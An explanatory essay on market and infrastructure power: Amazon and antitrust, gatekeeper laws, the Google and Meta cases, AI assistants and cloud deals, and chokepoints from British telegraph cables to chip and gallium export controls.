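Amazon decides how high a merchant's goods appear in its search results, what share of each sale it keeps and who sees the sales records. It can change all of these without changing the prices shoppers pay, so an economist who tracks only those prices will not notice. Some lawyers and political scientists argue that a platform's power lies in setting the terms on which other people trade, speak and find each other. In Dahl's vocabulary, a platform may have little power over shoppers, who can buy elsewhere, but a great deal over the merchants who need to reach them.

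### Khan's argument about Amazon

*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2016), the best-known statement of this view, argued that American antitrust law could not capture Amazon's power because since the 1970s courts had judged competition mainly by its short-term effects on consumers. Amazon kept its prices low and made very little profit, though by some estimates it took 46% of American online shopping at the time. Lina Khan, who wrote the paper as a law student, chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025.

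Khan starts with prices below cost. To win a predatory pricing case, a plaintiff has to show that the seller charged less than its costs and was likely to earn the losses back later. Judges have tended to doubt that a sensible company would try this, for reasons like McGee's about Standard Oil. Khan thinks it can make sense for a platform, and her main example is e-books. Amazon would buy a bestseller from the publisher for as much as $14.99 and sell it for $9.99, and through 2009 it sold around 90% of all e-books. In 2012 the Justice Department reviewed these prices and found that Amazon's e-book business as a whole had always made money. It saw no persuasive evidence of predation.

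Khan objects that the overall figure obscures why Amazon sold bestsellers cheaply. A shopper who buys socks that a supermarket sells at a loss can easily shop elsewhere next time, but a reader who buys a cheap e-book and a Kindle cannot easily take either to another bookseller, because the file opens only on certain devices. Suppose Amazon loses $5 on a reader's first book and later earns an extra 50 cents on each book that reader buys. It recovers the loss after ten more books, and any extra earnings after that are profit from the original loss.

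Amazon could also recover its losses on bestsellers in places where a court would not look. It could charge more for obscure titles, set different prices for different people, or collect the money from publishers. When Amazon renewed its contract with the publisher Hachette, it demanded payment for services as basic as the pre-order button. Khan shows that the legal test could miss this kind of recoupment, but she does not establish that it happened. By one count Amazon changed prices more than 2.5 million times a day, and she concedes that the evidence on trends is fragmentary.

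Khan's account of Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com, comes closer to the classic story of predatory pricing. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon in 2009, Amazon cut its prices for nappies and other baby products by up to 30%, and its software responded immediately to Quidsi's price changes. Quidsi's executives calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million in three months on nappies alone. Investors grew wary, and Quidsi sold itself to Amazon even though Walmart had bid more. Over the next few years Amazon reduced the 30% discount to 20% and the free year of fast delivery to three months. But it closed Quidsi in 2017, saying that it could not make the business profitable, so it is hard to say that the price cuts paid for themselves in that business. Khan would answer that Amazon gained more by deterring other potential competitors.

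The other half of her argument concerns Amazon's double role as owner of the marketplace and seller in it. More than two million outside merchants used the marketplace by 2015, and Amazon took between 6% and 50% of their sales. It could also see which products sold, and what shoppers searched for and failed to find. One merchant's sales of novelty pillows fell from up to a hundred a day to twenty after Amazon began offering the same pillows at the same price and gave its own listing the better position. Merchants take the risk of trying out new products, and Amazon can copy those that succeed. Shoppers may be no worse off, at least for a while, so a test based on consumer prices does not detect a problem.

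Khan proposed two remedies. Courts could go back to policing market structure, with a presumption against below-cost pricing by dominant platforms and limits on their entry into their customers' lines of business. Or governments could regulate platforms like railways, requiring them to serve everyone on equal terms. ITIF (2023), a report from a Washington technology policy think tank, calls her proposals unnecessary and harmful. A review on Econlib, an economics website, praises her survey of the case law but finds a "glaring hole" in her treatment of predatory pricing.

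In 2023 Khan's FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of punishing merchants who offered lower prices on other sites and of making fast-delivery status depend on using Amazon's warehouses. Predatory pricing was not their main charge. A complaint that Amazon keeps prices up fits the consumer standard that Khan had criticised, and was probably the safer case to bring. In October 2026 a judge refused to postpone the trial (Koenig 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). It is due to start in late March 2027.

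### Users as political allies

Political scientists usually distinguish two ways in which business influences governments. Companies lobby and make donations, and they can also threaten to invest elsewhere. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019) adds a third, platform power. Politicians who try to regulate a large platform risk angering the voters who use it every day, so they may drop the idea even without being lobbied. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, so fear of lost jobs cannot explain why governments were so cautious with them.

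Older monopolies did not have their customers as allies. Households depend on their electricity company but want the state to keep its prices down, and few people love it. People love Lego but could live without it. Culpepper and Thelen think that people both depend on and love platforms such as Amazon. Market power is necessary for this kind of influence but does not guarantee it.

Uber appealed to its users most openly. When an American city proposed rules it disliked, the company added a button to its app that let passengers send the city their objections. In California, Amazon paid for a referendum campaign against a tax on internet sales, under the slogan "More Jobs Not Taxes", and called it off once legislators agreed to delay the tax for a year. In an interview with Good Authority, the political scientist Kathleen Thelen gives a later example from Australia, where Google used its own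 services to lobby the public against a law that would make it pay for news.

Culpepper and Thelen also explain that the alliance between a platform and its users breaks when an issue makes people think as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument about Uber into one about tax evasion and the welfare state. The largest union commissioned comic films about a driver named Poul Uberman, which drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but restricted internet service, and the telecoms regulator still ruled against it in 2016. The alliance also depends on where the users vote. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city that regulates it, whereas Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, and cities have been much harder on Airbnb.

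Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases as illustrations, and they say that platform power is too recent for a systematic test. Still, the contrast between Uber and Airbnb supports their argument well, because it is hard to explain by lobbying budgets alone. They expect courts and competition authorities to be the most serious threat to platforms, since neither needs users' votes.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that American information industries since the telephone had all ended in monopoly. His new book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), describes what platforms take once people depend on them. A platform first attracts buyers and sellers with generous terms, then worsens the terms when they can no longer easily leave. In an interview, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (Cox, 2025), Wu defines extraction as the power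 to take more money and value from people than they would give up in a competitive market. The definition covers data, attention and time as well as money. Washington Monthly (2025) contrasts the book with criticism of platforms in the late 2010s, which focused on lost privacy, loneliness and political polarisation.

Wu's definition, like a markup estimate, depends on what people would have given up in a competitive market, which nobody can observe. Attention does not even have a price to start from.

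### Legal tests for a gatekeeper

Several governments have written tests for platform power into law so that they can act without first defining a relevant market and proving abuse in it, which can take years. A 2021 amendment to Germany's competition act applies to companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The best-known law is the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) of 2022, which gives the status of *gatekeeper* to companies that run an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The United Kingdom introduced "strategic market status" in 2024.

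| Test | What officials count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU gatekeeper | Turnover in the EU of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion; the same service in at least three member states; 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU | Whether a company above these thresholds has shown that it is not a gatekeeper, and whether one below them is |
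| UK strategic market status | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Whether the company has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in a particular digital activity |
| German paramount significance | No fixed figures | How far its dominance, money, data, integration and importance to other businesses let it influence competition in many markets |

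The EU figures, which Prighter's *Gatekeepers* reproduces from Article 3 of the act, measure size and reach. A service with 45 million users reaches about a tenth of the EU's population, but it may not be able to raise prices. If it stays above the user thresholds for three years, the European Commission also presumes that its position is entrenched. A company can try to rebut these presumptions, and in February 2024 the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing were not gateways, although both had enough users.

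The British test stays closer to the economists' view of power. A turnover threshold excludes only small companies (Inside Global Tech, 2024). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must then find lasting market power, looking at least five years ahead. It must also find strategic significance, but this requirement is weaker than it seems because the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA rely on any one of several conditions, including significant size in the activity. The CMA gave Google strategic market status for search in October 2025, and Apple and Google the same status for their mobile systems later that month.

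In Germany, the Federal Cartel Office decides which companies have paramount significance and can then forbid them specific practices, such as favouring their own products. It has named Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. This test is the closest to what Khan described, since officials can consider a company's data and its control over others' access to customers. It also gives companies the least warning, because it has no numerical threshold. In February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026), the office banned Amazon from controlling merchants' prices on its marketplace and ordered it to hand over €59 million in gains.

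### Drawing the market in court

American courts have no gatekeeper status to rely on, so a plaintiff under the Sherman Act has to prove that a company has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. The 5% price test that agencies use to define markets is little help with a free service, because 5% of zero is zero. Judges have instead looked at what each product does and where its users go when it is unavailable.

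**Microsoft.** The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 over its treatment of Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser. The browser could not replace Windows as an operating system, but programmers might in time have written their software for the browser instead, and users could then have changed operating systems without losing their programs. Microsoft's contracts with computer makers and internet providers kept Netscape out of the main channels for distributing browsers.

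Microsoft wanted the court to include Apple's computers and software such as Netscape's in the market. The appeals court refused in 2001 and counted only operating systems for computers with Intel-compatible processors, where Microsoft had over 95%. With Apple included, Microsoft would still have had more than 80%. The judges excluded Netscape's software because users could not yet switch to it from Windows, but still held that Microsoft had broken the law by suppressing it. Antitrust law can therefore protect a company that may later threaten a monopolist, even if its product is not yet part of the monopolist's market.

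The same court threw out the order to split Microsoft in two. The government settled that year, on terms that let computer makers install and promote rival software.

The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had argued for a wider market that included every place people go with questions, such as Amazon for products and Expedia for travel. Mehta rejected this market because those sites answer only some kinds of question, while a general search engine answers all kinds. Google had about 89% of general searches in 2020. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

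Mehta kept AI chatbots out of this market because they had not replaced search engines, but a year later they influenced his remedies. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, partly because heavily funded AI companies now seemed better able to compete with Google than any search company had been for decades. He barred Google from making exclusive deals for search, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini, to keep it from repeating in assistants what it had done in search. He also ordered it to share some of its data and search results with competitors, including AI companies that qualify. Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal is not exclusive.

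Both sides have appealed. Google argues in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The federal government and the states want to end the payments to Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, along with the FTC's case against Meta (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). The data sharing has been slow to start, and at a hearing in October Mehta complained that preparations were dragging on (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

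**Meta.** The FTC sued Meta, which owns Facebook, in 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to get rid of competitors. The agency proposed a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta had hardly any competition except Snapchat. Judge James Boasberg rejected this market in November 2025 and added TikTok and YouTube, because people used them as substitutes for Meta's apps. Many TikTok users had turned to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok briefly went dark in the United States in January 2025, and people had gone to TikTok and YouTube during outages of Meta's apps.

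Meta's apps had also changed. On appeal, the company says friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These are Meta's own figures, and Meta decides what goes into the feeds, so the low shares may partly reflect its response to TikTok.

The date at which the court assessed the market mattered as much as the products included in it. Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its position when it bought Instagram. The FTC's narrow market definition was much more plausible in 2014, before TikTok existed. Nearly five years passed between the lawsuit and the decision, and changes in the market during that time weakened the case. Advocates of gatekeeper laws see this delay as their strongest argument.

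### AI assistants and agents

An *AI assistant* answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation, and an *agent* also acts on its user's behalf, for example by booking a hotel. Either could become a platform, since businesses will want to reach the people who use it. A search engine lets the user choose from a list of links, while an agent told to buy a kettle can choose the kettle itself. Whoever decides how the agent chooses therefore has more influence over the sale than the operator of a search engine does. An established platform can also shut agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser Comet can shop on Amazon for its user.

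The Google case suggests that defaults will matter a great deal. On Microsoft's browser, where Bing is the default, Bing had about 80% of searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence, from an experiment with American computer users. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But a third of the users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and many users did not switch back after the researchers changed their default. So trying a rival product affects people's choices much more than a menu does. A ban on exclusive deals may therefore not change much if people never try another AI assistant.

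The European Commission has gone further than American courts. In July 2026 it ordered Google to open parts of Android, its phone operating system, to rival assistants, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes. Rivals couldn't use some functions available to Gemini, such as waking to a spoken phrase and taking actions inside other apps. A separate decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with AI services that search the web. Google has challenged both decisions in court. In June the Commission provisionally ordered Meta, under ordinary competition law, to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp, as Mayer Brown reports.

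Data sharing may help competitors less than regulators hope. In the search study, a model based on the experiment predicted that giving Microsoft access to Google's data on queries and clicks would have little effect on Bing's market share. The result could be different for an AI company that starts with no search data.

Bundling, where a company sells or installs two products together, is harder for courts to judge. The government accused Microsoft of tying its browser to Windows, but the appeals court sent that claim back and required the trial court to weigh the benefits against the harm. The same test would apply to the assistants that Microsoft and Google include in their email programs, which many users may want.

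OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the DMA's gatekeeper threshold of 45 million. In August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT, the largest assistant, as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains. That law, which covers harmful content, requires OpenAI to assess risks and pay for audits but does not make it open its service to competitors. Gatekeeper status would require a separate decision under the DMA. OpenAI's valuation is well above the €75 billion threshold, so any dispute would probably be about which businesses count as ChatGPT's users and whether the service fits one of the DMA's categories, none of which is for generative AI.

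### Cloud companies and their AI partners

The cloud companies that rent compute to AI developers are often also their investors. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of the deals between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers in return for rights to a share of revenue or profits, some say in decisions and, in some cases, exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it renting the investor's chips, the investor gets the $3 billion back as revenue and gains a large customer.

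The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. Khan had described a similar use of customer information at Amazon, which reportedly used data on start-ups' growing cloud use to choose which ones to invest in. The study listed these effects as possibilities to watch and did not conclude that any deal was illegal. Merger law is also poorly suited to such partnerships. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not taken control since then.

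Some of the staff's concerns quickly became outdated because OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from more than one provider and can take new work elsewhere. Moving their existing work may still be slow and expensive.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were gatekeepers although they fell short of the DMA's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Counting monthly users suits social networks much better than cloud providers, whose customers are mostly businesses. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way ...*, citing Reuters, reports that a final decision is expected within weeks and that Amazon has 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25%.

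Under the Commission's guidelines of September 2026, a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. Amazon's cloud has a smaller share than that but could still become a gatekeeper. The Commission would act because customers depend on the service, and would give much less weight to whether Amazon could raise prices on its own. Amazon replies that the market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already helps customers switch.

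### Whom the rules protect

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, makes the broadest case for treating AI as a platform problem. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) and *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that the same few companies own the data, the cloud and the apps through which people will meet AI. A start-up with a better model still has to rent computing from one of them and reach its customers through another, so the large companies profit whether or not the start-up succeeds. In the institute's view, fines and voluntary promises don't change this. It wants firm rules made in advance, limits on one company owning several of these layers, and a requirement that companies show their products do no harm.

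The market figures in the previous section count against part of AI Now's argument. Model use is fragmented, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew very large while renting computing power from their rivals. AI Now could answer that both had to give up revenue, information or freedom of choice to grow. Its case is weaker on models than on cloud computing and phones, where a few companies control access.

Critics of platform regulation reply that it protects competitors at the expense of users. American courts have long said that antitrust law exists to protect competition rather than individual competitors, and a rule that stops a company from favouring its own service may stop it from offering a better product. Apple held back its AI features from the EU in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and European users got them months after Americans. Google said in the same year that its changes under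 the act had cut free clicks to the sites of hotels and other businesses by up to 30%, because comparison sites had taken their space in search results. Both companies had reason to make the law look bad, but users are worse off when a product arrives late, and the hotels were among the small businesses that the rules were supposed to help.

The objection is weaker where the competitors are also customers. A merchant on Amazon competes with Amazon and pays it for every sale, and an AI developer competes with the cloud company whose chips it rents. Both are buying a service, so even a strict consumer standard could protect them from an unfair change of terms. Users can also lose when a free product gets worse. In the search case, Mehta cited a 2020 internal Google study which found that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue.

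Correcting people's beliefs about Bing and removing the friction of switching may bring modest gains. By the search experiment's estimates, doing both would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points and make each user better off by about $6 a year.

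## Control of infrastructure

Merchants accept Amazon's terms because they cannot reach enough shoppers without it. Some political scientists and economists apply the same reasoning to cables, payment systems, computer chips and metals. In their view, an actor has power if it controls a *chokepoint*, a step that others depend on and cannot replace in time. Market share is only a rough indicator of this power. A company that makes 90% of a component has little of it if customers could switch to another maker within a week, while a company with 20% may have a lot over customers who designed their products around its parts.

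### Dependence between states

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the theory for trade between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, so either could hurt the other by stopping it, but they rarely stand to lose equally. Suppose a small country exports $10 billion of goods a year and sells $4 billion of them to a large neighbour, which imports $200 billion in all. If the trade stops, the small country loses the buyer of 40% of its exports, and the neighbour loses 2% of its imports. Because of that difference, the neighbour can ask for political favours without ever stopping the trade. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state can steer its trade towards small partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s.

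Hirschman squared each trading partner's share of a country's trade to measure how heavily the country relied on a few partners, and so how politically dependent it was. The index that competition agencies now apply to mergers grew out of this measure.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", by which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own semiconductors.

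### Hubs and the states that control them

Hirschman described dependence between two countries, but a country can also put pressure on companies in third countries. When the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, it threatened companies in other countries with renewed penalties. Many of these applied to foreign firms, including some with no American presence, and they had force largely because the United States is so important to international finance. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a general theory of this kind of power.

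New members of a network tend to join where most others are already connected, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Companies create these hubs for convenience or profit, without foreign policy in mind. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, began in the 1970s because European banks and some American ones feared depending on a system that belonged to the bank now called Citibank. SWIFT became a much larger hub than the one they had avoided, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

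A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, or threaten to, which is called the *chokepoint effect*. The state can also collect information from what flows through the hub. This is the *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate.

A state with authority over a network's hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue this by comparing financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could monitor traffic and exclude a country if they agreed to do so. On the internet, American agencies could make companies hand over information without asking any ally, but the government lacked the domestic institutions to force other countries off the network. American market size and military strength were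 the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference.

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term by reference to any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, so it could apply to companies as well as states.

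### Britain's telegraph cables

The first cable across the English Channel opened in 1851 and the first across the Atlantic in 1858. King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs* attributes Britain's lead to its virtual monopoly of the technology, the capital and gutta-percha, a latex from Malay peninsula trees used to insulate undersea wires. Britain's merchant fleet and empire also supplied customers. *British cable telegraphy in World War One* (Bruton) puts Britain's network at around 100,000 miles of undersea cable by the late nineteenth century. An August 1914 newspaper in the Papers Past archive gives Germany's as 10,000 miles.

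In 1902 a telegraph cable across the Pacific completed the "All-Red Line", a route round the world that came ashore almost entirely on British territory, which atlases coloured red. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military strategy, calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. British companies also owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables.

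The British state owned little of the cable network. Tworek's *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2016) shows that most cables belonged to private multinational companies, often Anglo-American ones with headquarters in London, and that German officials wrongly counted them all as British and under state influence. The government's power came mainly from its control over who could land a cable on British soil. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiation, it refused permission for a German-American cable. The company routed the cable through the Portuguese Azores instead, and in 1900 opened what was then the longest undersea cable in the world. Britain's censorship of messages from South Africa during the Boer War of 1899–1902 alarmed German and French officials more, because it suggested what might happen in a war with them.

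In 1912 Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence approved a plan to cut Germany's main international cables. Just after midnight on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a coded telegram reached a Post Office superintendent named Bourdeaux at Dover. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, his ship, the *Alert*, sailed at 01:52 and was dragging a hook along the seabed by 03:15. Within hours it had cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world. Other crews cut the German lines between Liberia and Brazil and between the Azores and New York.

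The panopticon effect followed from the chokepoint effect. Germany now had to send its messages over neutral countries' cables, which crossed British-controlled territory, so Britain could demand copies, as Boyd explains in *The security of subsea cables*. British censors were already at work from Cornwall to Hong Kong. About 180 of them at offices in the United Kingdom handled 50,000 messages a day, another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas, and together they examined 80 million messages during the war. The interceptions included the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico American territory, and which helped bring the United States into the war. Other governments also read telegrams, with neutral Denmark and Germany both starting on 1 August, according to the history site EHNE. But they could read only what passed through their own offices, whereas Britain controlled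 routes that other countries used.

German retaliation did less damage. Submarines cut cables between Britain and its neutral neighbours from 1915, and one repair team found a note on the seabed that read "No more Reuter war-lies on this line." Britain controlled enough of the North Sea to repair the cables. At the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the staff of a British station laid a fake cable, which a German landing party cut in November 1914.

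### Radio as a way round

Germany began looking for a substitute for British-controlled cables well before the First World War, when Britain used its control of them against Germany in earnest. From about 1908, Germany's generals and its Colonial Office feared that Britain would dominate radio as well as cables, so they paid the German company Telefunken to build wireless towers in the colonies.

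Wireless had no cable to cut, but an enemy could capture its stations. British and Australian forces had captured or destroyed many of Germany's colonial stations by early 1915. A powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, could still reach one at Sayville on the American east coast, though about a tenth of its transmissions failed to arrive in early 1915 and the US Navy supervised the American end. The encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online reports that German news sent by wireless was reaching about 2,000 American newspapers by October 1916, with little effect on neutral opinion. American marines seized Sayville when the United States entered the war in April 1917. Planned stations in China and Java never worked properly for Germany. Anyone with a receiver could also listen to radio signals, and the British had a copy of the German naval codebook.

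Shortwave radio was the first real substitute for cables. It displaced them for long-distance messages from the late 1920s and, together with the Depression, nearly bankrupted the cable companies. When Germany needed a substitute in 1914, the search for one had produced little more than an inferior channel that Britain could intercept.

In a Substack essay, Aashish Reddy describes Britain's cable network as a close historical analogue for concentrated AI. He argues that Britain's leverage came from a technology with high fixed costs and strong network effects, from scarce complements such as landing rights and repair ships, and from rules that operated through routing, prices and censorship instead of treaties. Countries without leading AI could likewise become "model-takers", and others could restrict or withdraw their access to foreign models and computing. He adds that Britain's advantage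 lasted only while the alternatives were expensive or worse.

The point about scarce complements holds up best. A German-American company could lay the longest cable in the world in 1900, so by then Britain relied on its territory, repair capacity and navy rather than on technology that its rivals lacked. The closest parallels in AI are chipmaking steps such as lithography and advanced packaging, where a single company is the main or only supplier. The claim about rules built into the network fits less well, since private companies ran the cables in peacetime and London applied general censorship only in war, when it was an organised state operation and hardly deniable. Korinek and Vipra judge network effects to be weaker for AI models than for digital platforms, which casts doubt on that part of the comparison as well. The cables also served few people directly. Müller's *Beyond the Means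 of 99 Percent of the Population* takes its title from Henniker Heaton, a British politician who claimed to speak for the 99% whom the telegraph did not reach. A government that cut its neighbour off from AI today would interrupt services that ordinary voters use.

### Chips, metals and models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its government makes none of these chips, but American law applies to Nvidia, which meets Farrell and Newman's first condition, jurisdiction over the hub. Chinese companies have got round the controls by smuggling chips and by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (dpa-AFX) describes a case in which prosecutors say smugglers moved serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by Singh in *US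 moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, estimates that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to block China's indirect access to American AI. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence to obtain advanced chips, and the rule also covers foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had faced scrutiny over ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspect of diverting chips to China.

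Data-centre operators must also check their customers more closely. This creates a modest panopticon effect, because the US government could use the records to see who is renting large amounts of computing power. The second condition, institutions able to act, has been harder to meet. The Commerce Department took the unusual step of noting that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the order, and the Treasury secretary had recently accused Commerce of delaying tougher controls.

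**Metals.** China placed gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, under export licensing in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. It suspended the ban for about a year in November 2025, during a trade truce. Akimitsu reports that the price of gallium outside China rose sharply after the restrictions. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and the last foreign producers had stopped since 2020. This case is closer to Hirschman's theory than to Farrell and Newman's, because China is almost the only seller of gallium and the metal flows through no shared network, so China has almost no trade between other countries to monitor.

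**Clouds.** Amazon and Microsoft, which hold more than half of the European cloud market, are subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a company to hand over data that it stores abroad. European governments that run their services on these clouds are already exposed to the panopticon effect, and would be exposed to the chokepoint effect if Washington ordered the companies to stop serving them.

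AI developers have cut off access to their own models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking programmers in China from its service. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu responded within days by offering to help OpenAI's customers switch to their services. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Developers cannot cut off access to a model that someone has already downloaded, but a government can forbid its use. Singh reports that Chinese laboratories fear the United States will do this to their open-weight models.

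### When a cheap input matters

Market power works through price, and a cheap input leaves little room for it. Akimitsu writes θ for an input's share of a product's cost:

θ = p × x / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the quantity used to make one unit of the product, and C is the cost of making that unit. A small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. A large rise in p to k times its original level multiplies C by 1 + θ(k − 1) if the maker keeps using the same quantity.

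A product that costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of some metal has a θ of 0.1%. If the price of the metal rises tenfold, the maker pays $100 for it and the product costs $10,090, an increase of 0.9% that few buyers would notice. If the maker cannot get the metal at all, it loses the whole $10,000 of output. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in minerals is losing the supply, and that their price matters little.

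Barrot and Sauvagnat, whom Akimitsu cites, found that natural disasters that hit suppliers also caused large losses for their customers, mainly where the input was specialised and hard to replace.

But when an input is a small share of a company's costs, the company can also stockpile it cheaply, so one that has been cut off once should be better prepared the next time. Suppose a chip maker would lose $50 million for every month without gallium, needs 24 months to arrange another source and holds enough for 6. A complete cut-off would cost it 18 × $50 million, or $900 million. If it spends $100 million a month on production and gallium is 0.1% of that, another six months' supply would cost $600,000 and reduce the possible loss by $300 million.

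Advanced AI chips are a large part of an AI developer's costs, so price matters as well as supply. A stockpile of chips loses value as each new generation comes out, and rented computing cannot be stored.

### Measuring dependence

The example suggests that an investigator needs to know which substitutes exist, how much worse or more expensive they are, and how many months would pass between stocks running out and substitutes becoming available. A share of 99% does not measure any of these. The estimates below are rough, particularly for time.

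| What the user depends on | Nearest substitute | Drawback | Time to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's own cables, 1914 | Neutral cables | Britain read the messages | Almost none |
| Germany's own cables, 1914 | Radio | Unreliable, and open to interception | Shortwave came in the late 1920s |
| Chinese gallium | New refining elsewhere | Higher price, with little effect on the cost of a chip | Probably years |
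| Nvidia chips, for China | Chips rented abroad | Washington can restrict the rental | Short, until the 2026 rule |
| A closed AI model | A rival or open-weight model | Often weaker, by about four months for the best open ones | Days for simple uses |

A measure of leverage is incomplete if it counts only the user's losses, because the party that holds the chokepoint may lose something too. In Hirschman's theory, leverage depends on the difference between the two sides' losses. Huang has long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, which would mean that withholding them harms the United States as well. A threat that would harm the sender nearly as much as the target is hard to believe, so it has little effect on the target's behavior.

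### Building around a chokepoint

The usual objection is that a state which uses a chokepoint pushes others to find alternatives. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman made a similar criticism of his own earlier theory, which had stopped at the imbalance between the dominant and the dependent country. A dependent country tends to put more effort into escaping than the dominant one puts into preventing it, because the dominant one has other concerns.

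The history of the cables supports the objection only in the long run. Germany spent heavily on radio once it feared British control of the cables, and radio eventually ended their dominance, but Britain's leverage lasted through the First World War, the war for which it had planned. Switching to radio also made messages easier to intercept. In 1945 a British midget submarine cut the Japanese cable linking Saigon with Singapore and Hong Kong to force Japanese messages onto radio, so that the Allies could read them.

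China has tried hard to reduce its dependence on foreign chip technology. In August 2023, ten months after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC made it without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands bars ASML from selling to China. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the weaker Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, which preserved demand for domestic chips.

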